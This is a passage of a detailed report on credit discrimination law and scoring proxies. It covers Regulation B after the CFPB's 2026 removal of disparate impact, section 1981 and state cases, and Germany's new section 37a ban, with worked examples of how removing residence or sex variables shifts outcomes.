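The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 is the main US federal law against lending discrimination. It covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance, but not citizenship, immigration status or the number of dependants. Lenders may consider those last three within the limits of Regulation B, the rules that implement the Act. Until July 2026, Regulation B also recognised challenges to a neutral variable because of its unequal effects. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes these rules, has removed that provision, and two groups of plaintiffs have sued to restore it.

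### Dependants, childbearing and immigration status in Regulation B

According to FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, a lender may ask about the number and ages of an applicant's dependants and what they cost, if it asks without regard to sex or marital status. It may not ask about birth control, plans to have children or the ability to have them. A lender that asks only women about dependants breaks the rule even if it does not score the answer. GPO's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* (2014), an official copy of the earlier regulation, has the same wording. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, published by the non-profit National Consumer Law Center, confirms that the 2026 amendments did not change these provisions.

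The current text of Regulation B, in the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, also bars lenders from using assumptions or "aggregate statistics" about how likely any category of people is to have or raise children, or to lose income for that reason. Deducting points from all married women under 35 because many of them will have a baby would clearly be unlawful.

Points for existing dependants are harder to classify. The invented scorecard deducts 15 points from people with three or more dependants. A lender might defend this by arguing that parents lose earnings when a child is ill, but the rule appears to forbid relying on group statistics about parents' future income. The lender could instead argue that these borrowers have less money left each month, which is a matter of present costs that it may ask about. The text of the rule does not settle whether a lender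 may deduct the points if its only evidence is past default rates.

Other provisions help parents with low or irregular incomes. If an applicant relies on child support, the lender must count it as income to the extent it is likely to arrive consistently. The lender may not ignore earnings because they come from part-time work, and must judge their reliability from the applicant's own circumstances.

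Lenders may also ask about and consider immigration status, along with any other information they need to establish their rights regarding repayment. The official commentary explains that immigration status and ties to the community, including "continued residence in the area", can affect a lender's ability to collect a debt. A lender may therefore distinguish between a long-settled permanent resident and a student on a temporary visa. It may not consider national origin, but refusing someone for not being a US citizen does not automatically count as national origin discrimination. The Supreme Court had already made the same distinction for employment in *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973).

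A lender that scores residence for everyone, citizens included, does not need this special permission. Regulation B lets it consider almost any information, as long as it does not use the information to discriminate. American lenders often use "length of residence" to mean time at address, and Regulation B's sample letter lists it under that name as a reason for refusal. The 2026 amendments kept the duty to give refused applicants specific reasons, so applicants can at least find out that length of residence counted against them.

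A lender that considers credit history must, if the applicant asks, also consider information suggesting that the history is misleading. A recent arrival with a thin credit file who repaid loans in India for twenty years could therefore ask the lender to look at those records. Under the commentary, the lender must consider records from outside the credit bureaus only if they concern the kinds of credit it would otherwise consider. It may still refuse the loan.

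### The effects test and the rule of April 2026

The old commentary described an effects test, Regulation B's name for disparate impact. A practice that had a disproportionately negative impact on a protected group could be unlawful, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably achieve as well by means with a less disparate impact.

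CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule published on 22 April and effective from 21 July, deleted the test and added a sentence stating that the Act does not provide for it. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed to the proposal, and adopted it unchanged.

The CFPB bases its case against disparate impact liability under ECOA on the statute's wording. ECOA forbids lenders to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" a protected trait. The CFPB contrasts this with laws under which the Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact claims. Employment law forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" employees, and the Fair Housing Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of a protected trait. ECOA has no such phrase about consequences. The CFPB is also concerned that fear of liability leads lenders to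 consider race or sex when they design their policies, and discourages them from using new methods that could expand access to credit.

Critics see support for disparate-impact liability in ECOA's text. The Supreme Court used the statute's phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact, three years before Congress passed ECOA. They also note that courts setting punitive damages under ECOA must consider how far the violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are not. The CFPB answers that the Court used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably in *Griggs*, and that the damages provision may refer to degrees of intent.

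The CFPB has more trouble with the Fair Housing Act's section on lending. Like ECOA, that section forbids discrimination without mentioning effects, yet in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) the Supreme Court held that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB replies that other provisions of the housing law support the Court's reading, including an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the law covered only deliberate discrimination. ECOA has no equivalent, but the Court explained its reading of the lending section so briefly that it is unclear how much this difference matters.

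The two sides also disagree about a 1976 Senate report, which stated that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives, and named *Griggs* as a guide. Supporters of the new rule object that Congress had written the ban on discrimination two years earlier. But Congress re-enacted all of ECOA in 1976, as the CFPB itself recounts, so the report accompanied the law that lenders must follow today. A judge who considers legislative history will probably find the report persuasive, but one who thinks the text is clear may not consult it.

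Appeals courts have given little guidance on whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two have assumed that it does and two have accepted such claims with little analysis, though the Supreme Court set aside one of those judgments on other grounds. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. An applicant can therefore still bring a disparate impact claim under ECOA, but, as NCLC notes, the court would have to reject the CFPB's interpretation.

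### The lawsuits against the rule

Two non-profits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, and two companies that help lenders test for discrimination, BLDS and SolasAI, sued the CFPB in Washington on 27 May 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *CFPB Sued Over Fair Lending Rule Under Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (2026), they argue that the CFPB misread ECOA, allowed too little time for comments and failed to weigh the costs, and that its acting director, Russell Vought, has no authority to issue rules.

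The court may never decide what ECOA means, because the plaintiffs must first show that the rule harms them, and none of them is an applicant whom a lender refused. Mayer Brown considers the companies better placed to show harm than the non-profits, because one of them, SolasAI, alleges that clients have already cut their spending on its services. If that is true, some lenders started testing less before the rule took effect.

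The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, their main arguments were due by 29 September and the CFPB's reply by 10 November, with further filings in December. On 29 October, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a second lawsuit in federal court in Massachusetts. Rouzer (2026) announced that case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs and so has a stake in the dispute.

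### Proxies that lenders choose on purpose

The amended commentary still forbids lenders from designing or applying neutral criteria as proxies to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected trait. Suppose an internal email shows that a lender introduced a five-year residence requirement to reduce its number of Mexican customers. The requirement would be unlawful because its purpose was to discriminate by national origin. If the email mentioned only "non-citizens", ECOA might not prohibit the requirement, because citizenship is not one of the Act's protected traits.

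Regulation B treats accidental proxies differently from deliberate ones. In the thousand-applicant example, leaving out nationality tripled the weight on short residence, although nobody intended it. If the omitted trait were national origin, the model would have the same flaw, but its unequal effect would no longer be a violation.

In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory intent means acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. By that standard, a lender that knows its score disadvantages applicants of Mexican origin may lack discriminatory intent if it keeps the variable for its accuracy. Its refusal to consider an equally accurate alternative might help prove intent, but would seldom be enough alone.

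Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep estimating the demographic make-up of their applicant pool to check for unequal effects. The CFPB declined to confirm this but did not forbid the practice. Lenders still have reasons to test, because unequal effects still matter under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws.

### Families with children in housing credit

The Fair Housing Act covers loans to buy, improve or maintain a home, and loans secured by one. It protects familial status, which generally means having a child under 18 in the household, and includes being pregnant or in the process of obtaining custody of a child. A mortgage lender that deducts points for each child under 18 at home treats families worse because of a protected trait, and showing that the deduction makes the score more accurate would not be a defense.

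A deduction for dependants of any age is less direct, because the count may include an elderly parent or an adult student. But many dependants are children, so the deduction will probably affect families with children more than other applicants, and those families could challenge it as disparate impact. An affordability check that counts the living costs of every household member is easier to defend, because it treats adults and children alike and measures money the household needs.

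This protection usually depends on whether a parent lives with the child. In the earlier example of a separated couple, the mother lives with her two children and has familial status, but her former partner, who pays maintenance and lives alone, generally does not. If a mortgage lender counts everyone with a right to maintenance as a dependant, he loses points for the same two children but has no claim based on familial status. He might have a claim based on sex, since most parents who pay maintenance are men.

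In 2014 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $5 million to settle allegations by the US Department of Housing and Urban Development that it had discriminated against mortgage applicants who were pregnant or on maternity leave. A lender may check whether an applicant will have enough income to repay, but it cannot assume that a woman on leave will not return to work.

In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed repealing its regulation on disparate impact. The National Consumer Law Center argues that borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims, because these rest on the Fair Housing Act as the Supreme Court interpreted it in *Inclusive Communities*. A bank may therefore have to justify the effects of a variable in its mortgage score, even though Regulation B no longer requires it to justify the same variable in its credit card score.

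### Section 1981 and lending to non-citizens

Section 1981, a civil rights law from after the Civil War, gives all persons the same right to make contracts as white citizens. Several federal courts have interpreted it as forbidding private businesses to discriminate against non-citizens. A plaintiff must prove intent, so unequal effects alone are not enough. But a lender's written rule that applies only to non-citizens can itself show that intent.

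In *Perez v. Wells Fargo*, the plaintiffs had temporary protection from deportation under DACA, a programme for people who came to the United States as children. They alleged that the bank had refused them credit because of their immigration status. In 2017 a federal court in California allowed their section 1981 claim to proceed, even though Regulation B lets lenders consider that status. The bank later settled and agreed to open its lending to DACA recipients.

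*Juarez v. Social Finance* concerned the online lender SoFi's refusal to lend to DACA recipients and to permanent residents whose green cards had less than two years left. In April 2021 another federal court in California declined to dismiss the section 1981 claims. SoFi did lend to other non-citizens, but the green card rule is hard to describe as neutral because no citizen could fail it.

Most green cards last ten years and holders can renew them, so the test was as poor a guide to who would leave as the expiry date of any other renewable permit. Some recently married spouses receive a two-year card and have to apply to remove the conditions on their residence. Their expiry date reflects how recently they became residents more than whether they plan to stay.

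SoFi later settled, paying compensation and changing its lending rules. Neither case led to a final judgment on whether a lender could justify such restrictions, for example with evidence that it cannot collect debts from people who leave.

Section 1981 also offers less protection in some parts of the country. In *Bhandari v. First National Bank of Commerce*, a bank had refused a credit card to an Indian citizen who lived permanently in the United States. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held that section 1981 does not forbid private discrimination against non-citizens, and reaffirmed this in 1989. A green card rule like SoFi's could therefore be challenged under section 1981 in California but not in Texas.

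### State law and the Earnest settlement

Every state except Mississippi has a law against credit discrimination, according to NCLC, and several of these laws protect more traits than ECOA does. States also differ over whether unequal effects are enough to make a lending decision unlawful, without proof of intent. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful under state law. California's Unruh Act expressly protects citizenship and immigration status, but generally requires proof of intent.

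In July 2025, Massachusetts applied its consumer protection and fair lending laws to the automated scoring system of Earnest, a student loan company. Earnest reached a $2.5 million settlement with the state's attorney general, Andrea Campbell, over two of its criteria. One was the cohort default rate, the share of former students from the applicant's college who had defaulted on their loans. Campbell alleged that using it disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Like Svea Ekonomi in the Finnish case, Earnest judged individuals partly by other people's repayment records.

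The other criterion was immigration status. Until 2023, Earnest automatically refused applicants without at least a green card. Campbell alleged that this created a risk of discrimination by national origin. She also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had not always given refused applicants accurate reasons.

Earnest denied wrongdoing. Besides paying the $2.5 million, it agreed to set up fair lending tests, internal controls and risk assessments for its models, and to report to the attorney general on its compliance. Because no court ruled on the allegations, the settlement does not establish that either criterion was unlawful. Still, it gives other lenders in Massachusetts a reason to test both the variables in their scores and any automatic refusals made before scoring.

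### The same residence criterion as a refusal and as a score

Suppose a lender of personal loans has 1,000 applicants, 200 of them of Mexican origin. Eighty of the 200 and 40 of the other 800 have lived in the United States for less than five years. Everyone else qualifies for a loan. The lender could refuse the 120 recent arrivals automatically, or it could deduct points for short residence and let a good payment record offset the deduction. Under the points system, half of the recent arrivals in each group would still qualify.

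| Treatment of recent arrivals | Approved, Mexican origin | Approved, others | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic refusal | 60% | 95% | 0.63 |
| Deduction of points | 80% | 97.5% | 0.82 |

Under Regulation B as amended, the lender may use either system unless it chose the criterion to disadvantage people of Mexican origin or another protected group. Section 1981 offers applicants little help, because the criterion also affects citizens who have returned from abroad. If the lender refused only recently arrived non-citizens, those applicants could sue under section 1981 in courts that accept such claims.

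The automatic refusal would be much harder to defend under a state law that tests effects. Suppose that 15 of the 120 recent arrivals would default, and that the points system refuses 60 people, including 12 of those 15. The lender approves the other 60, and 57 repay while three default. If it earns $300 on each good loan and loses $3,000 on each bad one, it gains $17,100 and loses $9,000, so it is $8,100 better off than if it had refused all 120. The lender could therefore hardly claim a business need for automatic refusal, which earns it less money and excludes twice as many people.

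The points system could still face a challenge. The lender refuses 20% of applicants of Mexican origin and 2.5% of the others, though the gap is less apparent in the adverse impact ratio of 0.82. The lender would need evidence that length of residence predicts default, preferably among people of the same national origin. Even then, applicants could win by showing that another method, such as checking job security, would serve the lender equally well and produce a smaller gap. If the loans were mortgages, applicants could make the same argument in every state under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers discrimination by national origin.

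## When removing the variable works and when it fails

If a lender removes length of residence from its model, recent arrivals no longer lose points for it. But the lender has to refit the model, and a related variable can then gain weight, so recent arrivals may still lose points.

### Deleting residence from the thousand-applicant example

In this example, 200 foreign nationals and 800 citizens apply to the lender. Of these, 120 foreign nationals and 30 citizens have short residence. Using the model that scores residence, the lender refuses these 150 people, so it approves 40% of foreign nationals and 96% of citizens.

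If residence were the only variable, removing it would make the model predict the average risk, 4.75%, for every applicant. That is below the 6% cut-off, so the lender would approve all 1,000.

Now suppose the lender also knows whether each applicant's oldest account is new. New accounts belong to 110 of the 120 recently arrived foreign nationals and to 60 citizens who have always lived in the country. Having a new account does not itself make anyone more likely to default. But the average risk of these 170 people is

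(110 × 8% + 60 × 4%) / 170 = 6.6%

The lender therefore refuses all 170. It predicts 4.4% for everyone else and approves them.

The table also shows the lender's expected profit if it earns €60 on each repaid loan and loses €940 on each default. A loan with a 6% risk of default then breaks even.

| Variables in the model | Foreign nationals approved | Citizens approved | Adverse impact ratio | Expected profit |
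|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residence | 40% | 96% | 0.42 | €14,600 |
| None | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | €12,500 |
| Account age | 45% | 92.5% | 0.49 | €13,500 |

When account age is available, removing length of residence gets only ten more foreign nationals a loan. The 30 returning citizens also get loans, but 60 other citizens, whose actual risk of 4% is the lowest in the example, are now refused. About a quarter of the improvement in the adverse impact ratio comes from refusing more citizens. The lender also does worse, since it turns away 20 more people and avoids almost no additional defaults.

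A scorecard with both variables would have added 2.7 percentage points for short residence and 0.6 for a new account. It would have made the same decisions as the model with residence alone. After residence is removed, a new account adds 2.2 points. By the omitted variable formula, 1.6 of these points reflect nationality and 0.6 reflect residence.

Removing length of residence from a more flexible model can harm some applicants without helping any. A decision tree that used both variables together would have refused only the 110 recently arrived foreign nationals with new accounts, because recent arrivals with older accounts have an average risk of 5.75%. Removing length of residence from that tree would help no foreign nationals, and the same 60 citizens would lose their loans.

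### Conditions for adequate removal

Deleting a variable works best when it has little predictive value of its own. In the example, short residence adds only 1 percentage point to the risk among people of the same nationality. A lender that used only this 1-point difference would predict 5.6% for recent arrivals and 4.6% for everyone else, and would approve them all. If no correlated variable remains, deleting residence leads to the same decisions. The lender earns €2,100 less than before, but it had earned that money by using residence as a stand-in for nationality.

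Removing length of residence has a different effect in the first section's example, where it is a genuine predictor and 12% of recent arrivals and 6% of long-settled people default, whatever their nationality. Without this variable, the model would predict a default risk of 8.1% for all 2,000 borrowers. A lender with a cut-off of 8% would refuse everyone, including the 1,300 long-settled people whose risk is 6%, 400 of them foreign nationals. A lender that sets interest rates by risk would charge long-settled people more to cover recent arrivals' defaults.

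For removal to work, the remaining variables should also carry little of the same information. The lender can check this before deleting anything by testing how well the other variables predict nationality. It should not rely on the model's accuracy. Bartlett and Morse reported that removing three variables hardly lowered a model's AUC, but this could have meant either that the three variables contributed little or that others had replaced them. To find out which, a lender has to compare the decisions for each group before and after the deletion.

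The Federal Reserve Board's 2007 study is the best evidence for deleting a proxy. When the Board removed account age, recent immigrants' scores rose with hardly any loss of accuracy, so the other variables evidently could not reproduce its effect on those scores.

Another condition is that deletion should not leave any group worse off. Nobody should lose a loan because the new model overestimates their risk, and no protected group should fall further behind. The 60 citizens in the example show how a deletion can fail the first part of this standard. The standard is more workable than a ban on lowering anyone's rank, which would prevent almost every deletion. The Board's scores were ranks, so every gain for recent immigrants meant a lower rank for somebody else.

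Removing the variable can fail the second part because some proxies help the protected group. In the car loan study, having a job typical of women lowered the estimated risk more once the researchers left out sex, because occupation then reflected part of women's better repayment record. A lender that then removed occupation as a suspected proxy for sex would take this advantage away from women.

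The lender must also retest the model whenever it retrains it or adds a variable. If the lender only set the residence points in the two-variable scorecard to zero, the model would predict 4.8% for people with new accounts and the lender would approve everyone. If tested then, the deletion would appear to have worked. But the next time the lender fitted the model to its repayment records, the weight on new accounts would rise to 2.2 points and the refusals would return. Adding a variable later can have the same effect.

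### Automatic refusals

The easiest criterion to remove is a rule that refuses certain applicants before the lender scores them, such as everyone with less than two years' residence. Without the rule, the lender scores these people too, and their payment record and job can count in their favour. The rule has no weight that could pass to another variable, and removing it does not change anyone else's score. Other applicants lose out only if the lender has a limited amount to lend.

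The student loan company Earnest had a rule that refused applicants without a green card. A company that drops such a rule has no repayment records for the people it used to refuse, so its scorecard may misjudge them. It could start with smaller loans and track how these borrowers repay. Refitting the scorecard with their records may shift the weights, so the company then needs to test for proxies again.

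Some scorecards automatically refuse everyone who gives a particular answer, even though nobody wrote that rule. On the invented scorecard in the first section, an applicant with less than two years' residence can earn at most 50 points for payments, 25 for time in the job and 20 for having no dependants. The total is 95 and the cut-off is 100, so every recent arrival fails. A lender can find such hidden rules by calculating the highest total score possible with each answer.

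A lender that refuses everybody without a credit score would treat a newcomer unknown to SCHUFA like somebody who has failed to pay, because SCHUFA also calculates no score for people with outstanding payment problems until they have settled their debts. The lender could easily avoid this, since SCHUFA tells companies when it has no data.

### Dependants in a default model and in an affordability check

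Deleting the number of dependants from a default model removes a statistical association, but an affordability check without it leaves out a cost that the family still has to pay.

Suppose the lone mother of three in the earlier example has $3,200 a month after tax instead of $3,400. After housing costs of $1,900 and other debts of $350, she has $950 left, which is $75 less than the VA's minimum for a family of four. A lender that ignored her children would apply the $450 minimum for one person and approve a loan she cannot afford. If it used a single minimum of $700 for all households, it would still approve her, and it would refuse someone living alone who has $600 left, which is enough for one person.

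The new German law on consumer credit would also make it difficult to leave children out of this calculation, because a lender must consider the borrower's spending and may grant a loan only if the borrower is likely to be able to repay. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), in which the German parliament's legal affairs committee explains the law, states that before granting an overdraft, a bank should make sure the customer could repay it from spare income within twelve months. A parent who has €500 a month left after other expenses and spends €350 of it on children could repay €1,800 in that time. A bank that overlooked the children would allow an overdraft of up to €6,000.

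A lender can more easily drop the number of dependants from a default model, particularly if it already has a good affordability check. In the earlier example of double counting, large families who passed the check defaulted no more often than people without children, so removing the variable from that model would correct an error without losing useful information.

After a lender removes the number of dependants from a model, variables such as income per person, marital status and child benefit payments can still carry information about an applicant's family. After retraining the model, a lender that removed the variable because of its link with sex should therefore compare women and men with the same number of children, as well as women and men overall.

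### Excluding sex from fintech lending models

Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-discrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, trained models on a large public dataset from a global online lender and simulated its decisions under different laws on the use of applicants' sex. Under one, the lender could neither collect nor use this information, as is generally the case for non-mortgage loans in the United States. Under another, it could collect the information but not use it in scoring, and under a third it could do both.

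Prohibiting the use of sex as a variable substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced the lender's profit. Women in the data repaid better than men, and a model that excluded sex could not fully account for this. Suppose that among people with the same answers, half are women with a default risk of 7% and half are men with a default risk of 10%. A model that excludes sex predicts 8.5% for all of them. With a cut-off of 8%, the lender refuses everyone in the group, including the women, whose actual risk is below the cut-off.

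The researchers compared logistic regression with machine learning models and found that the machine learning models predicted default better, were more profitable and discriminated less. The discrimination in logistic regression came from omitted variable bias. In the machine learning models, it came mainly from changes in how the models were built, because the training procedure constructed and selected different variables from the raw data when sex was excluded. Deleting one input can therefore change which other inputs a lender uses, and a reviewer who checks only how the weights on the remaining inputs changed will miss this.

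These results come from simulations on past loans, so they do not show how applicants would respond to different decisions. They also do not carry over directly to nationality. In the thousand-applicant example, leaving out nationality helped foreign nationals because they have a higher average risk. In both cases, the lender needs to know who belongs to which group to measure the effect. Kelley and colleagues conclude that lenders should at least be able to collect such data for testing.

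### Section 37a of the German Federal Data Protection Act

Germany has removed several variables from credit scores by law. Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, in force since 20 November 2026, covers scores that predict a person's behaviour for decisions about contracts, as well as credit bureaus' scores of people's ability and willingness to pay. Companies may not create these scores using age, sex, name, address data, data from social networks, payments into and out of bank accounts, or special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin.

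A lender that voluntarily stops scoring length of residence while its competitors continue will attract the recent arrivals they refuse. In the thousand-applicant example, recent arrivals have an average risk of 7.4% and everyone else 4.3%. If recent arrivals came to make up more than about 55% of the lender's applicants, the average would exceed 6%, and a model with no other variables would refuse everybody. A legal ban prevents this because all lenders have to delete the variable at the same time.

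The previous law, section 31, allowed companies to use address data as long as a score was not based on it alone. A company could therefore comply by adding a second variable with very little weight. The legal affairs committee thought this rule did too little about the risk of discrimination and could be evaded, so the new ban has no exceptions within the scope of section 37a. Companies may still use addresses to contact people or to prevent fraud, for example by matching addresses in online retail.

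Biallo's *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (2026) reports that SCHUFA's new score did not use age, sex or names, so the ban on using them probably changes little there. The ban on address data could matter more, because the score gives points for time at an address.

### Whether time at address counts as address data

Neither section 37a nor the committee's explanation mentions time at address. One can argue that the law still rules it out, because it forbids any use of address data to create a score, and SCHUFA has to use a stored address and its date to calculate how long somebody has lived there. But the ban replaced a rule that lenders associated mainly with scoring people by neighbourhood, and time at address does not reveal where anybody lives, since twelve years in one flat earn the same points in a rich district as in a poor one.

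The broader reading fits the wording better, since the law has no exception for information derived from an address. It also fits the committee's concern about discrimination, because everyone who arrives from abroad starts with no time at their address. But a court could reasonably decide that length of residence is not address data. A data protection authority may decide the question first. Credit bureaus answer to the authority of the state where they are based (Bundesregierung, *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher*, 2026).

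It is still unclear what SCHUFA has done with the criterion. Hartmann (2026) writes in *Schufa* that the score still had twelve criteria on 21 October, a month before the ban took effect.

Consumers can now find out which of their data and which criteria a company used to score them, because Section 37a requires companies that create scores to disclose this on request. Companies must also disclose how they weighted the most influential criteria, how meaningful the score is and who received it. According to *Schufa* (Schaaf, 2026), this duty has applied to SCHUFA since 20 November. The text of the law does not require the person to have lost a contract first, whereas the Federal Court of Justice tied the right to detailed information under the GDPR to a decision with serious consequences.

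Dropping time at address would give recent arrivals only limited help. In the earlier comparison of four applicants, the recent arrival had 221 fewer points than the native who had stayed in the same house for 21 years. Without time at address, the gap would still be 133 points, all from the bank contract and credit card. The recent arrival would also lose the six points earned for eight months at one address, and so fall six points further behind the native who had just moved. If SCHUFA then refitted its score, account age and card age could gain weight, as account age did in the thousand-applicant example.

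### The variables that remain

| Variable | Named in section 37a? | What it can still reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time at address | disputed | a recent move, including one from abroad |
| Age of oldest bank contract or credit card | no | arrival as an adult, or youth |
| Length of residence | no | birth abroad, or the age of people who never left |
| Remaining validity of a residence permit | no | foreign nationality |
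| Nationality | no | nationality itself |
| Number of dependants | no | sex or marital status, depending on the definition |

Section 37a does not restrict the use of nationality, which is surprising in a law partly intended to prevent discrimination, though ethnic origin falls under the ban on special categories of data. A bank that asks applicants how long they have lived in Germany can therefore argue that section 37a allows it to score the answer. Other laws may restrict the use of nationality, including national rules under Article 6 of the Consumer Credit Directive.

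The ban on age could be an obstacle, because a bank that gave more points for 50 years of residence than for 30 would in effect be scoring most native applicants by age. A scorecard that stops adding points after ten years largely avoids this, since every adult who has always lived in the country gets the same number of points.

Account age is similarly linked to the holder's age, yet section 37a permits it. The ban on bank account data concerns money going in and out, and does not mention when the account was opened. Young people can therefore still score lower because their accounts are new, even though no score may use their age. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?* reports that younger people have complained about SCHUFA's new score, and that the local consumer advice centre considers their complaints only partly justified.

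The law also removes information that could help newcomers. Regular salary payments into an account can show that a person with a short history can repay, but they may no longer be used in a score. The committee reasoned that payments reveal a great deal about people's private lives. Lenders may still have to consider income in an affordability check, but the result does not improve the applicant's score. One consumer whose complaint vzbv collected reported having no debts and more than €300,000 available at any time, but scored 695 out of 999. A newcomer with a good salary can have the same difficulty showing a bureau that they can pay.

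For any variable that remains, the company must still be able to show, by a scientifically recognised statistical method, that the data are relevant to the behaviour the company is predicting. This general requirement excludes useless variables but not accidental proxies, because the law does not expressly require a comparison within groups.

### The dispute over the ban

Bitkom (2026), Germany's digital industry association, objects to the blanket ban on address data. It argues that statistical relevance should determine which data a company may use, and that the ban could harm fraud detection systems. In its entry in the parliament's lobbying register, *Nichteinführung d. § 37aAbs.2Ziff.1d) BDSG-E vorges. Verbots jeder Nutzung v. Anschriftendaten* (2024), the credit bureau Creditreform Boniversum calls for keeping the old rule.

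The objection about fraud is weaker than the one about relevance, since the committee expressly left the established address checks outside the ban. Deleting a good predictor can harm safe borrowers, but allowing any relevant variable would also allow accidental proxies. Companies that score by address reply that they now compare very small areas, often with fewer than ten households. That reduces the risk of judging a whole street by its poorest residents, but it makes the figures less reliable. In an area of eight households, one default produces a rate of 12.5%, and the other seven families may have nothing in common with the person who defaulted.

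The far-right party AfD raised a different objection in the committee. It predicted that consumers would consent to the use of the banned data to get better terms, and that less informative scores would lead to loans for people who could not afford them. The committee's explanation partly supports the first prediction, because it keeps the GDPR's exceptions for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract or based on explicit consent. But section 37a's conditions apply to all scores of the kinds it describes, so it is doubtful whether consent makes the banned data available again. Consent must also be freely given, which is hard to show if refusing means paying more for a loan.

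Consumer advocates worry that the law covers too little. In *Faires und transparentes Bonitäts-Scoring gesetzlich verankern*, the consumer federation vzbv welcomed an earlier draft in principle but noted that section 37a could apply only where a score has a decisive influence on the contract. It wanted parliament to consider objective criteria for when that is the case. Without them, a lender could argue that section 37a does not apply because an employee makes the final decision and the score is only one factor.

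The federation returned to this problem in June 2026, asking whether the new rules would reliably cover all external credit scores. It also asked how lawmakers would prevent companies from using characteristics that have nothing to do with payment, and called for a way to consider individual hardship. The first question is more pressing because SCHUFA has other models besides the published one, including a separate score for mortgages, according to research by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung summarised in *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026). If SCHUFA removed time at address only from the published score, a recent arrival could still lose points for it when applying for a mortgage.

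## Remedies that keep, correct or replace the information

Deleting length of residence may do little for recent arrivals, because the model can shift that variable's weight to related ones. A lender can instead measure whatever makes recent arrivals riskier, such as insecure jobs, or keep the variable and change how the model uses it.

### Measuring the cause directly

In the thousand-applicant example, suppose again that half of the foreign nationals and none of the citizens have insecure jobs, which add 6 percentage points to their risk. A lender that checks employment contracts and scores job security would predict a risk of 4% or 5% for people with secure jobs, depending on their length of residence, and 10% or 11% for people with insecure jobs. With a cut-off of 6%, it would approve 100 of the 200 foreign nationals and all 800 citizens. Its expected profit would be €17,100, compared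 with €14,600 with the model that scores only length of residence, so the checks are worthwhile if they cost less than €2.50 per application.

The adverse impact ratio rises only from 0.42 to 0.50, and 40 long-settled foreign nationals with insecure jobs are refused loans they would have received before. But the lender no longer refuses anyone whose risk is below its cut-off. It may still have to justify using job security, because that criterion also excludes far more foreign nationals than citizens.

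Credit records from the country of origin fill in the years missing from a local record. On SCHUFA's 2026 scale, the 40-year-old recent arrival receives 23 points for address, bank contract and credit card. Counting a 21-year-old bank contract and a 16-year-old credit card from abroad would raise the total to 156, six more than the native who has just moved receives. The Federal Reserve Board found that recent immigrants repay better than their US records predict, which suggests that the missing years contain useful information. However, the Board had no foreign records, so it could not estimate how many more immigrants a lender could approve by using them, or how many of those immigrants would default.

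Foreign records would also help some migrants more than others. They would not help a person from a country without a credit bureau or a refugee who cannot obtain the documents.

Rent and phone bills create a record from the first month in a country. In 2016, the US Federal Trade Commission recognised that scores using other kinds of data could help people who pay their rent on time but have no credit history (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022, *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*). German law limits this approach because section 37a bars scores from using payments into and out of bank accounts.

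The new data can also act as a proxy. In 2017 the CFPB assured the lender Upstart that it would not take enforcement action over its model, which used applicants' education. According to Kumar and colleagues, several Democratic senators objected that using this information could lead to discrimination against minorities.

### Supermarket purchases and the gap between women and men

In *Properties of Alternative Data for Fairer Credit Risk Predictions*, Lee and Yang (2024) tested how new data affects a model's accuracy for each sex. They combined the repayment records of 30,005 credit card customers with their purchases at a supermarket chain under the same ownership, which operates in Asia and Africa. Women made up 14% of the customers and defaulted more often than men (9.7% compared with 8.0%).

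Lee and Yang's basic model used credit scores, income, employment and number of dependants. Its AUC was 0.675 among men and 0.660 among women. They then retrained the model, adding spending on one of 410 product categories each time. About half of the categories narrowed the gap between the sexes, a quarter widened it and the rest made no significant difference. Spending on frozen nuggets and breaded meats widened it most. Adding spending on bar soap made the model more accurate for women than for men.

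Spending on a product can reveal a customer's sex, and it can also predict default better for one sex than for the other. Feminine hygiene products and canned meat revealed sex about equally well, but the hygiene products widened the gap between the sexes and the canned meat narrowed it. Strong proxies had a larger effect in either direction. If purchases predict default better for women than for men, a model that can infer sex can use that difference even if it isn't given customers' sex.

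These results concern accuracy among people who already had a card, so they do not show whether more women would get one. Only about 400 women in the data defaulted, and the 1,500 random splits used to test each category all drew on the same customers, so some of the differences between categories may be due to chance. Only 56% of the categories made the model more accurate overall, which is a weak reason to use data on people's grocery purchases.

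Lenders can limit the harm from new data by using it only to reconsider applicants they would otherwise refuse. A newcomer with eight months of rent payments could then get a loan, and nobody would lose one because of a late phone bill.

### Averaging out the protected characteristic

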